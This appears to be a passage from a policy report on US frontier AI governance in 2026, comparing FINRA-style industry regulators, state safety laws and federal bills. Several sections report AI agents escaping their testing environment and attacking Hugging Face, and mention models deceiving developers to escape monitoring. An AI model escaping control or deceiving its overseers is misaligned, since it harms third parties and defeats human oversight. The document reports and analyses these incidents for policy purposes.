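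In *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, Frazier (2026) argues that this requirement undermines the reason for having an SRO. In the 1930s, the SEC's chairman wanted exchanges to regulate themselves while government kept a "shotgun, so to speak, behind the door". Gaps emerged, and in 1975 Congress gave the SEC much more control over the exchanges' rules and discipline. Tighter supervision makes a private regulator more accountable, but it also brings the approvals, appeals and delays that self-regulation was meant to avoid.

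In April 2026, Thomas thought minor changes to an AI regulator's rules could take effect immediately, as FINRA's do. By July, he had concluded that the nondelegation doctrine requires the supervising agency to approve every new rule. Approval can be quick if a statute sets a deadline, but minor changes would still take longer than under his earlier proposal.

Thomas also values SROs for a political reason. Since the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, presidents can remove the heads of independent agencies at will, but they can't remove the board of a private nonprofit. This protection is limited because the president would control the supervising agency, which in Thomas's design could veto candidates for the board, refuse its budget and edit its rules.

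### The proposals of 2026

In June, Google proposed a "frontier AI regulatory organization", or FARO. Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) calls this a middle way between over-regulation and no regulation. Developers of frontier models would have to join, and the Commerce, Treasury or Energy Department might supervise the organization. At first, membership would be required of companies that had trained a model with at least 10^26 operations, ten times the threshold in the EU's AI Act. A test of what models can do would later replace the 10^26 threshold.

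Until the FARO had its own technical standards, auditors would check once a year whether each developer had followed its own safety framework. The developer would also attest that it had followed the framework before releasing a significantly new model. These checks would make it harder for a company to ignore its framework, but a company with a weak framework could pass easily.

On 14 July, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published his own version, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. Under his plan, developers would at first voluntarily share models with a new standards body up to 30 days before release. Once the body's tests had been shown to work, a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States. The plan would therefore eventually require prior approval, though from an industry-funded body rather than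 a government office. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the labs, which antitrust law might prevent them from arranging themselves.

The reaction was surprisingly warm. Microsoft's Satya Nadella endorsed the idea, and both Altman and Elon Musk called it thoughtful. According to Kahn, even David Sacks, who generally opposes anything like licensing, told people it had merit and was better than direct government regulation. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) found that Amodei, Altman and Hassabis all now wanted outside scrutiny of frontier models before release and a body that could limit access to the most dangerous ones. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio understood why Hassabis wanted to start with a voluntary scheme, but insisted on a precise plan for making it compulsory.

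Three days after the essay, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan, for an AI regulator that would report to the SEC. The White House was reviewing the plan. The report, which Claims Journal republished as *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), did not make clear what tests the regulator would run, who would fund it or what the SEC would do. The SEC knows more than any other agency about supervising SROs but much less about biological weapons, and Thomas notes that it lacks the security clearances to assess such threats.

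A formal process appealed to developers partly because the government had just intervened against particular models without one.

### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had been discussing a standards body before Amodei called on 12 September for AI companies to coordinate on testing and auditing, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that the three companies were working on one, as The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

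Google, OpenAI and Anthropic first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration, and the companies decided to go ahead without it. They tentatively called their planned body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. Her article summarises The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, which relied on unnamed sources.

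The Authority would set voluntary standards for testing models before release, for reporting safety incidents and for the qualifications of outside auditors. In September, the three companies were still discussing who could join and whether the Authority would test models itself, according to *AI風險丨谷歌OpenAI和Anthropic傳成立安全標準機構* in the Hong Kong outlet 信報財經新聞. It was not publicly known how the Authority would be funded or whether it could punish members.

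Although the companies took FINRA as their model, this plan leaves out the features that give FINRA its power: compulsory membership, rules that a government agency approves, and penalties with legal force. The plan has more in common with Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme. It might still be useful. If three leading labs agreed on how to test for dangerous capabilities, their results would be easier to compare, and a later law could adopt the tests.

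The government was meanwhile pursuing a separate voluntary arrangement, the White House accord that six companies signed on 29 September. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, described it as a decision to stick with self-regulation. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reported that the signatories agreed in early December to hire outside auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards for their safety controls by 31 January. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

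It is a little odd that the companies will choose their auditors before their own minimum standards are due, and perhaps before the Authority exists to decide who is qualified. An early start is better than none, but the first audits could easily end up only checking that the paperwork exists.

According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), three bills in Congress would instead put a regulator inside the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

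### Five design questions

The plans have much in common, but they answer the practical questions differently or leave them open:

| | FINRA | Google's FARO | Hassabis's body | Thomas's design | Standards Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who must join?** | Every brokerage firm | Every frontier developer | Nobody at first; later, frontier models must pass its tests | Every US frontier developer; the rules also cover foreign models | Nobody |
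| **Who appoints the board?** | The board picks public governors; firms elect most industry ones | Not specified | Not specified | Firms elect industry governors; independents need support from both groups | Not announced |
| **Can it stop a release?** | It can suspend or expel a firm | Not spelled out | Eventually | Yes | No known power |
| **Who pays the testers?** | Members, through fees to FINRA | The developer hires its auditor | Mostly industry | Computing providers, through a charge | Not announced |
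| **Who hears appeals?** | FINRA, then the SEC, then a court | Not specified | Not specified | The board, then the agency, then a court | Not announced |

Treasury's reported plan is too vague for a column of its own.

FINRA pays its examiners from a common budget, so a firm can't replace one who asks awkward questions, whereas under the FARO a developer could choose a different auditor the following year. Google also wants auditors to work from "predefined, standardized, and focused sets of documents", to keep reports confidential, and to let the company fix problems before they finalise a report. Confidentiality and time to fix problems are sensible when a finding could help attackers, but auditors who see only a standard set of documents will probably miss whatever the company left out of them. Boeing's 737 MAX was certified partly because the engineers who needed to know about a change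 never learned of it.

Thomas would charge the companies that provide computing power, which would pass the cost on to their customers. No single developer could then cut off the regulator's funding by withholding its fee. If those companies took in $500 billion a year (an illustrative figure), a charge of 0.1% would raise $500 million. But the charge wouldn't entirely separate the regulator from its members, since Google both rents out computing power and builds frontier models.

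In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy compare industry-funded testing to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid the agencies that rated their products. Nguyen was the National Security Agency's chief AI officer, and Tabassi advised NIST on AI. The three argue that no money from AI companies should go to the people who define what "safe" means. The companies could pay for shared testing equipment, while public-interest institutions such as RAND carried out the tests.

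Their separation would remove an obvious conflict of interest. But it requires neutral funding every year, and Congress has so far given CAISI very little. Nguyen and colleagues also want each company to commit its funding and the testers' access to its models in the same multi-year agreement, so that it can't quietly withdraw either. Such an agreement seems easier to achieve and could be added to any of the designs in the table.

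They also worry that a body with early access to every frontier model would be one of the world's most valuable targets for spies, and that some of its findings would be national secrets. FINRA never faced this problem. They recommend deciding who may see what before the body makes its first secret finding.

Frazier objects to putting so many functions in one organisation. He would create several smaller bodies, each under an agency that already has expertise in its subject. One for cyberattacks might answer to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and one for biology to the Department of Health and Human Services. Private experts would write and run the tests, but a government agency would make or promptly review any decision to block a model.

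His division between testing and punishment is convincing, and it fits the *Alpine* ruling. Dividing the work by subject is harder, because the same model can help with both hacking and biology, so its developer might need to satisfy several bodies in the same month. An agent that escapes from its testing environment doesn't fit neatly under either subject. Frazier would let CAISI set the minimum tests and decide which models count as frontier, which would solve part of this problem.

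Another criticism is that all these bodies would cover too few problems. Tech Policy Press' *Google’s AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* argues that Google is helping to define "what counts as an AI problem" by giving catastrophic risks a special regulator and leaving most other harms to existing law. The FARO also would not make dominant companies give others fair access to computing power and models, which is the first thing Tom Wheeler, the former telecoms regulator, wants. These are good reasons to want other laws as well, but weaker reasons to widen the SRO's job, since a body of industry representatives is a poor choice to decide how much market power its own members should have.

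### Competing private regulators

FINRA has no rival, but several writers have suggested letting private regulators compete. *Regulatory Markets*, by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark of Anthropic, proposes that governments set the outcomes they want, such as an acceptable rate of accidents, and license private regulators to achieve them. Each AI developer would have to buy oversight from one of these regulators. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government could withdraw the licence of one whose clients did badly.

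This could work well where accidents are frequent enough to count. If one regulator's clients had 50 data leaks a year and another's had five, the government would know which to investigate. It would work less well for catastrophes, because neither regulator would probably have one on its record until it had already failed. Thomas makes the related objection that the government would have to run its own tests to know whether the private ones were any good, and so would repeat much of the work.

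An April 2025 proposal for "private governance" would make the arrangement voluntary. A developer that joined a government-authorised private body and met its standards would get protection from lawsuits over what users did with its models. If the government withdrew a body's authorisation because one member had been careless, every member would lose this protection, so members would have a reason to watch each other. Thomas points out that this incentive disappears in a body with very few members.

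The offer might still attract developers, who dislike lawsuits, but the public would lose some of its power to sue. This would matter little in the worst catastrophes, where lawsuits are a weak deterrent anyway, and more for ordinary misuse such as fraud, where a court can often identify the victim and the loss.

### A dangerous result a week before launch

Suppose a developer plans to launch a model on 30 June and gives it to outside evaluators on 1 June. On 23 June, the evaluators find that it can break into the control systems of water plants without human help. As in the earlier example of a late release, the model is expected to earn an extra $300 million a week for 13 weeks, until a rival catches up.

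If the evaluators belong to a voluntary body, they report the result to the developer, whose managers decide what to do. The managers could add a filter, give the model only to trusted security experts at first, or launch as planned. Waiting four weeks would cost the developer $1.2 billion if its rivals didn't wait too. The body could object, or expel the developer if its rules allowed that. It could also warn the public if it hadn't signed a confidentiality agreement, but the developer might respond by refusing it access to the next model.

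The managers might well do the right thing anyway. Their own staff would know about the result, and a written warning would count heavily against them in court if someone later attacked a water plant. But they would be weighing a certain loss of $1.2 billion against a harm that might never happen and would mostly fall on other people.

Under a supervised body like the one Thomas proposes, the test result would trigger rules that every frontier developer had to follow. The developer could not launch until it had added safeguards and the model had passed further tests. A two-week delay would cost it $600 million. Its American rivals would face the same rules, so they couldn't gain by skipping the tests, though a foreign lab selling outside the United States still could.

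The developer might think the test was unrealistic and appeal. After *Alpine*, the supervising agency would probably have to review the decision before a block could stand. With a five-day deadline, the agency could rule before the planned launch date, but without one, an appeal might take six months, and the developer would lose the whole $3.9 billion even if it won. A law that creates the power to block a model therefore also needs to set a deadline for hearing the appeal, as Frazier recommends.

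Most of the board's industry governors would have a conflict of interest in that appeal, because they would come from rivals that profit from the delay. Thomas sees the rivalry as useful, since each member will want the regulator to scrutinise the others. The rivalry is useful for inspections, but it is a good reason to exclude competitors from the board's decisions on whether a particular model may launch.

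The developer might also have been using the model internally since May. Hassabis's compulsory test would apply before deployment in the American market, so it might not cover internal use. Thomas would require models for internal use to pass safety evaluations too. That would come closer to covering cases like OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, where the agent escaped while the company was still testing it.

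## Laws and federal plans that bind developers in the United States

Frontier developers already have legal duties in California, although the industry regulators that Google and others proposed in 2026 do not exist yet. Similar duties begin in New York and Illinois on 1 January 2027. All three states require a developer to publish its own safety plan and can fine it for ignoring the plan.

### How a company's plan becomes binding

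Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025. The law requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. AGORA's copy of *California SB 53* (2025) lists ten topics the framework must cover, including danger thresholds, outside testing, the security of model weights, and risks from models the company uses only internally. The law doesn't set the thresholds, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) wrote that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards".

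Suppose a developer's framework says it won't release a model that could help novices make a biological weapon until a filter blocks 99% of dangerous requests. Releasing such a model with a filter that blocks 90% would break the law, even though no official chose the 99% figure. If the framework promised only "appropriate safeguards", the state would struggle to prove a breach.

The developer can also change its promise. SB 53 gives it 30 days to publish a material change and the reasons for it. The literal wording lets a company lower the figure to 90%, release the model the next day, and publish the change and its reasons a few weeks later. SB 53 was already in force in February 2026, but it did not prevent Anthropic from dropping its promise to pause training that month.

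*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), explains why a legislature might accept such a loose arrangement. Legislators risk locking in bad rules if they act early and leaving the public exposed if they wait. SB 53 lets companies design their own safeguards and gives officials ways to check what they report, which is supposed to produce evidence for better laws later. This answers Altman's worry about premature standards well, because the law doesn't fix any technical standard. The checks are the weaker part of this approach, and Singer and colleagues want California to build up independent evaluation and make sure the government hears enough about serious incidents.

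### Three versions of one law

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out that the three state laws have the same core. A frontier model is one that took more than 10^26 operations to train, including later fine-tuning. The main duties apply to a frontier model's developer if the developer and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. A "catastrophic risk" is a risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident.

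Besides the framework, a large developer must publish a report with each new frontier model. The report must summarise the developer's tests for catastrophic risk, the results, and how much outsiders were involved. The developer must also send the state a confidential summary of the risks from its internal use of its models, normally every three months.

The laws differ mainly in these ways:

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
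|---|---|---|---|
| **Start date** | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but 2028 for the framework and audits |
| **Deadline for reporting a critical incident** | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| **Deadline if lives are in imminent danger** | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| **Independent audit** | No | No | Every year |
| **Registration with the state** | No | Every two years | Every year |
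| **Maximum fine** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

Only the state's attorney general can sue for these fines.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. This registration rule is a little like licensing, but the statement covers matters such as the company's addresses, owners and contacts, and developers don't have to pass a safety test to file it. The more important difference from California is that New York creates a new office, which developers pay for, with the power to write rules. The office could demand more information without another law.

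Illinois went further by requiring audits. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires that the auditor have access to all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted documents. This access is much broader than the standard set of documents Google proposed for its industry regulator. The developer pays the auditor but can't make the fee depend on the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

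The auditor checks whether the developer obeyed the Act and followed its own framework, so a company with a weak framework could still get a clean report. The developer also chooses the auditor, as it would under Google's plan.

Legislators weakened the first two laws before they took effect. California dropped a requirement for audits starting in 2030 and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. The original RAISE Act set fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing the bill with a nearly verbatim copy of California's law, and that legislators then negotiated some stricter terms.

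By 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill, which passed the state House unanimously and lost only five votes in the Senate, according to the Daily Herald.

### What a $1 million fine can deter

For a developer with annual revenue of $50 billion, a first fine of $1 million is 0.002% of revenue. The EU's maximum fine for the same company would be 1,500 times as large.

In Coglianese and Lazer's model, a company takes a safety measure only if it costs less than the expected penalty for skipping it. If California had a 50% chance of proving a breach, the expected fine would be at most $500,000. In the earlier example, delaying a launch by a week costs $300 million. A court might find several violations in one release, but it would have to find hundreds before the fines mattered much.

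Developers have other reasons to comply. Most of the duties add little work, because the leading companies already publish frameworks and reports. Staff who work on critical risks are legally protected from retaliation if they report a violation to the attorney general, which makes hiding one riskier. A proven violation could also worry business customers and help people who sue the company later. For a company preparing to go public, as Anthropic and OpenAI both have been, a state lawsuit could cost far more than the fine.

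Legislators can also pass a stricter law if companies ignore a mild one. These pressures will probably work better at getting companies to publish documents than at getting them to delay a profitable model, and developers' voluntary promises have also been weakest on delays.

### The first alleged breaches

A watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 less than six weeks after the law took effect. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that reached the "high" threshold for cybersecurity risk in OpenAI's framework. The group said the framework therefore required safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI didn't appear to have put them in place. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, told Fortune (2026) that the alleged breach was especially embarrassing because SB 53 sets such a low floor.

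OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". According to Fortune, the company said the extra safeguards were necessary only if high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. It had explained this in the model's safety report.

OpenAI wrote the framework and may be right about what it meant, but a company that can benefit from its own ambiguity has little reason to write clearly. Courts often interpret unclear insurance contracts against the insurer that drafted them, and a legislature could require courts to treat safety frameworks the same way.

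The July attack on Hugging Face did not trigger SB 53's disclosure and enforcement rules, according to a Politico report cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Under the statute, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the attack fell far short of the threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. A model's deception of its developer to escape monitoring can count even if nobody is hurt, but only if it occurs outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and materially increases catastrophic risk.

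An earlier draft of the bill might have covered the attack. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, one of the changes made to satisfy opponents limited certain kinds of incident to those that "actually result in harm". *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, considers the gap a mistake. New York and Illinois copied the definition, so their 72-hour deadline would probably not have applied either.

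In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, although it had lobbied against the bill a year earlier. An expert quoted by Fortune thought this might also hinder competitors, which is the familiar charge of regulatory capture. The request was still good if it would make companies report attacks like this.

California then turned to older laws. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation in September and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of the month (California Attorney General's Office, 2026). He sued the company on 16 November. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the suit relies on public nuisance law and the state's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices.

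The complaint alleges that about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face for roughly two and a half days. It also alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the suit seemed to single out the company over a problem that every major lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He added that OpenAI had since published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards.

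Pusateri has a point, since Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes. But those would not excuse OpenAI if it misled the public about how many it had had. No court has yet tested either side's account.

The Unfair Competition Law has a maximum penalty of $2,500 per violation, so the penalties for 400 violations could match SB 53's maximum fine. If a court counted each of a million misled users as a violation, the total could reach $2.5 billion. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged practices and obey a court order to change them. A general law against deceiving the public may therefore deter developers more than SB 53, which was written for frontier AI.

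Other states have used similar tools. In June, Florida sued OpenAI and Altman under its own trade practices law, accusing them of hiding ChatGPT's risks, the Associated Press reported. In August, several attorneys general wrote to OpenAI about the Hugging Face attack (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026).

### The fight over preemption

Congress can preempt state laws with a floor, which lets states add stricter rules, or a ceiling, which doesn't. The technology industry has mostly wanted a ceiling. Critics object most strongly to proposals that would remove state rules without replacing them with federal ones.

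The ten-year "learning period" that Cruz raised at the May 2025 hearing was a proposal of this last kind. That month, the House passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on enforcing many state AI laws, but the Senate removed the moratorium in July by 99 votes to 1. Supporters tried again in November with the annual defence bill. In a letter opposing the attempt, 36 attorneys general from both parties argued that states must be free to apply existing laws to AI and write new ones, according to the California Attorney General's Office (2025).

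In December 2025, President Trump tried to limit state AI laws by executive order. The order relied on Justice Department lawsuits against states and cuts to their federal broadband funding, IAPP explains. A president can't repeal a state law by executive order, so the administration would have to persuade a court that the law conflicts with the Constitution or an existing federal statute. New York still enacted the RAISE Act days after the order. In March 2026, the White House published a legislative framework that asked Congress to replace state AI laws it considered burdensome with a national policy, which the order could not do.

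The main argument for preemption is that a patchwork of state laws is expensive to follow. Altman told the Senate that 50 sets of rules would be "quite bad". The law firm Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the Illinois Act as part of an "emerging patchwork".

State laws on frontier safety so far differ little. A developer can write one framework for all three states, report every incident within 72 hours, register twice, and pay for one audit a year. The laws also let officials accept an equivalent federal rule on incident reporting in place of the state's own, although Illinois will do so only if the federal rule includes audits. Dozens more states could add conflicting rules, and laws on uses of AI such as hiring already vary more.

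A better argument for preemption is that if every developer follows the strictest state's law, legislators in Illinois can set rules for a company in Texas, whose residents can't vote them out. Governor JB Pritzker's answer, reported by Capitol News Illinois, is that Congress ought to pass a similar law but has been unwilling. That defence is reasonable while no federal law exists, but would be weaker if Congress passed a serious one.

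Amodei sensibly proposed in June 2026 that Congress preempt state laws only if it enacts something at least as strong as Anthropic's own framework, and only on the safety functions that the federal law covers. States could still regulate matters such as child safety. Anthropic should not decide what counts as strong enough, but the principle doesn't depend on its framework.

### Voluntary testing and the summer interventions

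Federal testing of frontier models began with agreements in August 2024, under which OpenAI and Anthropic would give the AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, access to major models before and after release. The companies kept the final decision on whether to release a model.

In June 2026, Trump signed an executive order that set up a process for developers to share frontier models with federal evaluators. The order disclaims mandatory licensing, so the framework is formally voluntary. According to Axios, Amodei thought it should require tests for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research.

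The suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 and the limits on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 that summer were less voluntary. Anthropic received a binding export-control order, whereas OpenAI received a request that it could in principle have refused. But a developer that gets such a request now has to consider that officials might suspend its model too.

This kind of informal pressure is close to prior approval, but without a published test for getting approved. A company that gives in to a phone call from officials has the advantages of neither self-regulation nor a government standard. Under self-regulation, it could decline without fearing a penalty from the state, and under a government standard it could read the rule beforehand, see whether its rivals have to follow it too, and challenge a decision in court. The public may also never learn what officials asked for or why.

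The one advantage of informal pressure is speed. If officials learned that a model could shut down hospitals, few people would want them to wait for Congress. But an emergency power to block a model could be nearly as fast, and the law could require officials to give written reasons within days and let the block lapse unless they justified it. The EU's interim measures are closer to this than anything the American government used in the summer of 2026.

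### Plans for a federal law

Most of the bills in Congress would do more than make developers follow their own plans. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to take part in an Energy Department testing programme and hand over whatever the programme needed, including code and model weights. A developer that refused would be barred from deploying its model, and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day if it deployed the model anyway.

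The bill is stricter than any of the state laws because the government would do the testing. Developers would have to take part in the programme but would not have to pass it, so the bill stops short of full prior approval. However, it would also require the department to propose a permanent system of oversight, which could include licensing.

The safety board bill that Senators Schatz and Warner introduced a year later would allow fines of up to $250,000 per violation per day. Even these daily fines look small compared with the value of an early launch. Over four weeks, the maximum Schatz-Warner fine for one violation is $7 million and the minimum Hawley-Blumenthal fine is $28 million, while a four-week delay costs the developer in the earlier example $1.2 billion. A court order to withdraw the model would be a much stronger threat than either fine.

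Amodei's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2", published in November 2026, sets out the most ambitious of these plans. The plan would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators at frontier labs, and would let the government block training it considers too risky. It would also make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one.

The plan's main advance would be to regulate what happens inside a lab. The state laws make developers report on internal risks, but the developer still decides how to use its own model. The Hugging Face attack happened during testing, and evaluators inside OpenAI might have noticed the agents' earlier escapes. But blocking a training run is harder to justify than blocking a release, because officials would have to judge a model that doesn't exist yet. The plan would therefore need clear criteria and a quick appeal,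 or it could repeat the problems of the Fable suspension on a larger scale.

Amodei and the White House disagree sharply on state laws, since he would let states pass stricter rules in most areas. The supervised industry regulator that Google and Hassabis proposed could be added to Amodei's plan, but his plan relies more on the government's own power to say no.

Congress is unlikely to settle any of this before the new year. Bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats won both houses in the November elections, so they will then control the committees that decide which bills get a hearing.

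Democrats will not control the White House, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, which is 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. A safety law that Trump opposed would therefore need many Republican votes. Hawley's bill is evidence that some Republicans would be interested, though probably not enough. But Trump can't preempt state laws without Congress. The most plausible bargain is a federal safety law with real testing requirements in exchange for limits on state laws about the same risks. If the two sides can't agree, Trump can veto new safety rules, Democrats can block preemption, and developers will still have to follow state laws.
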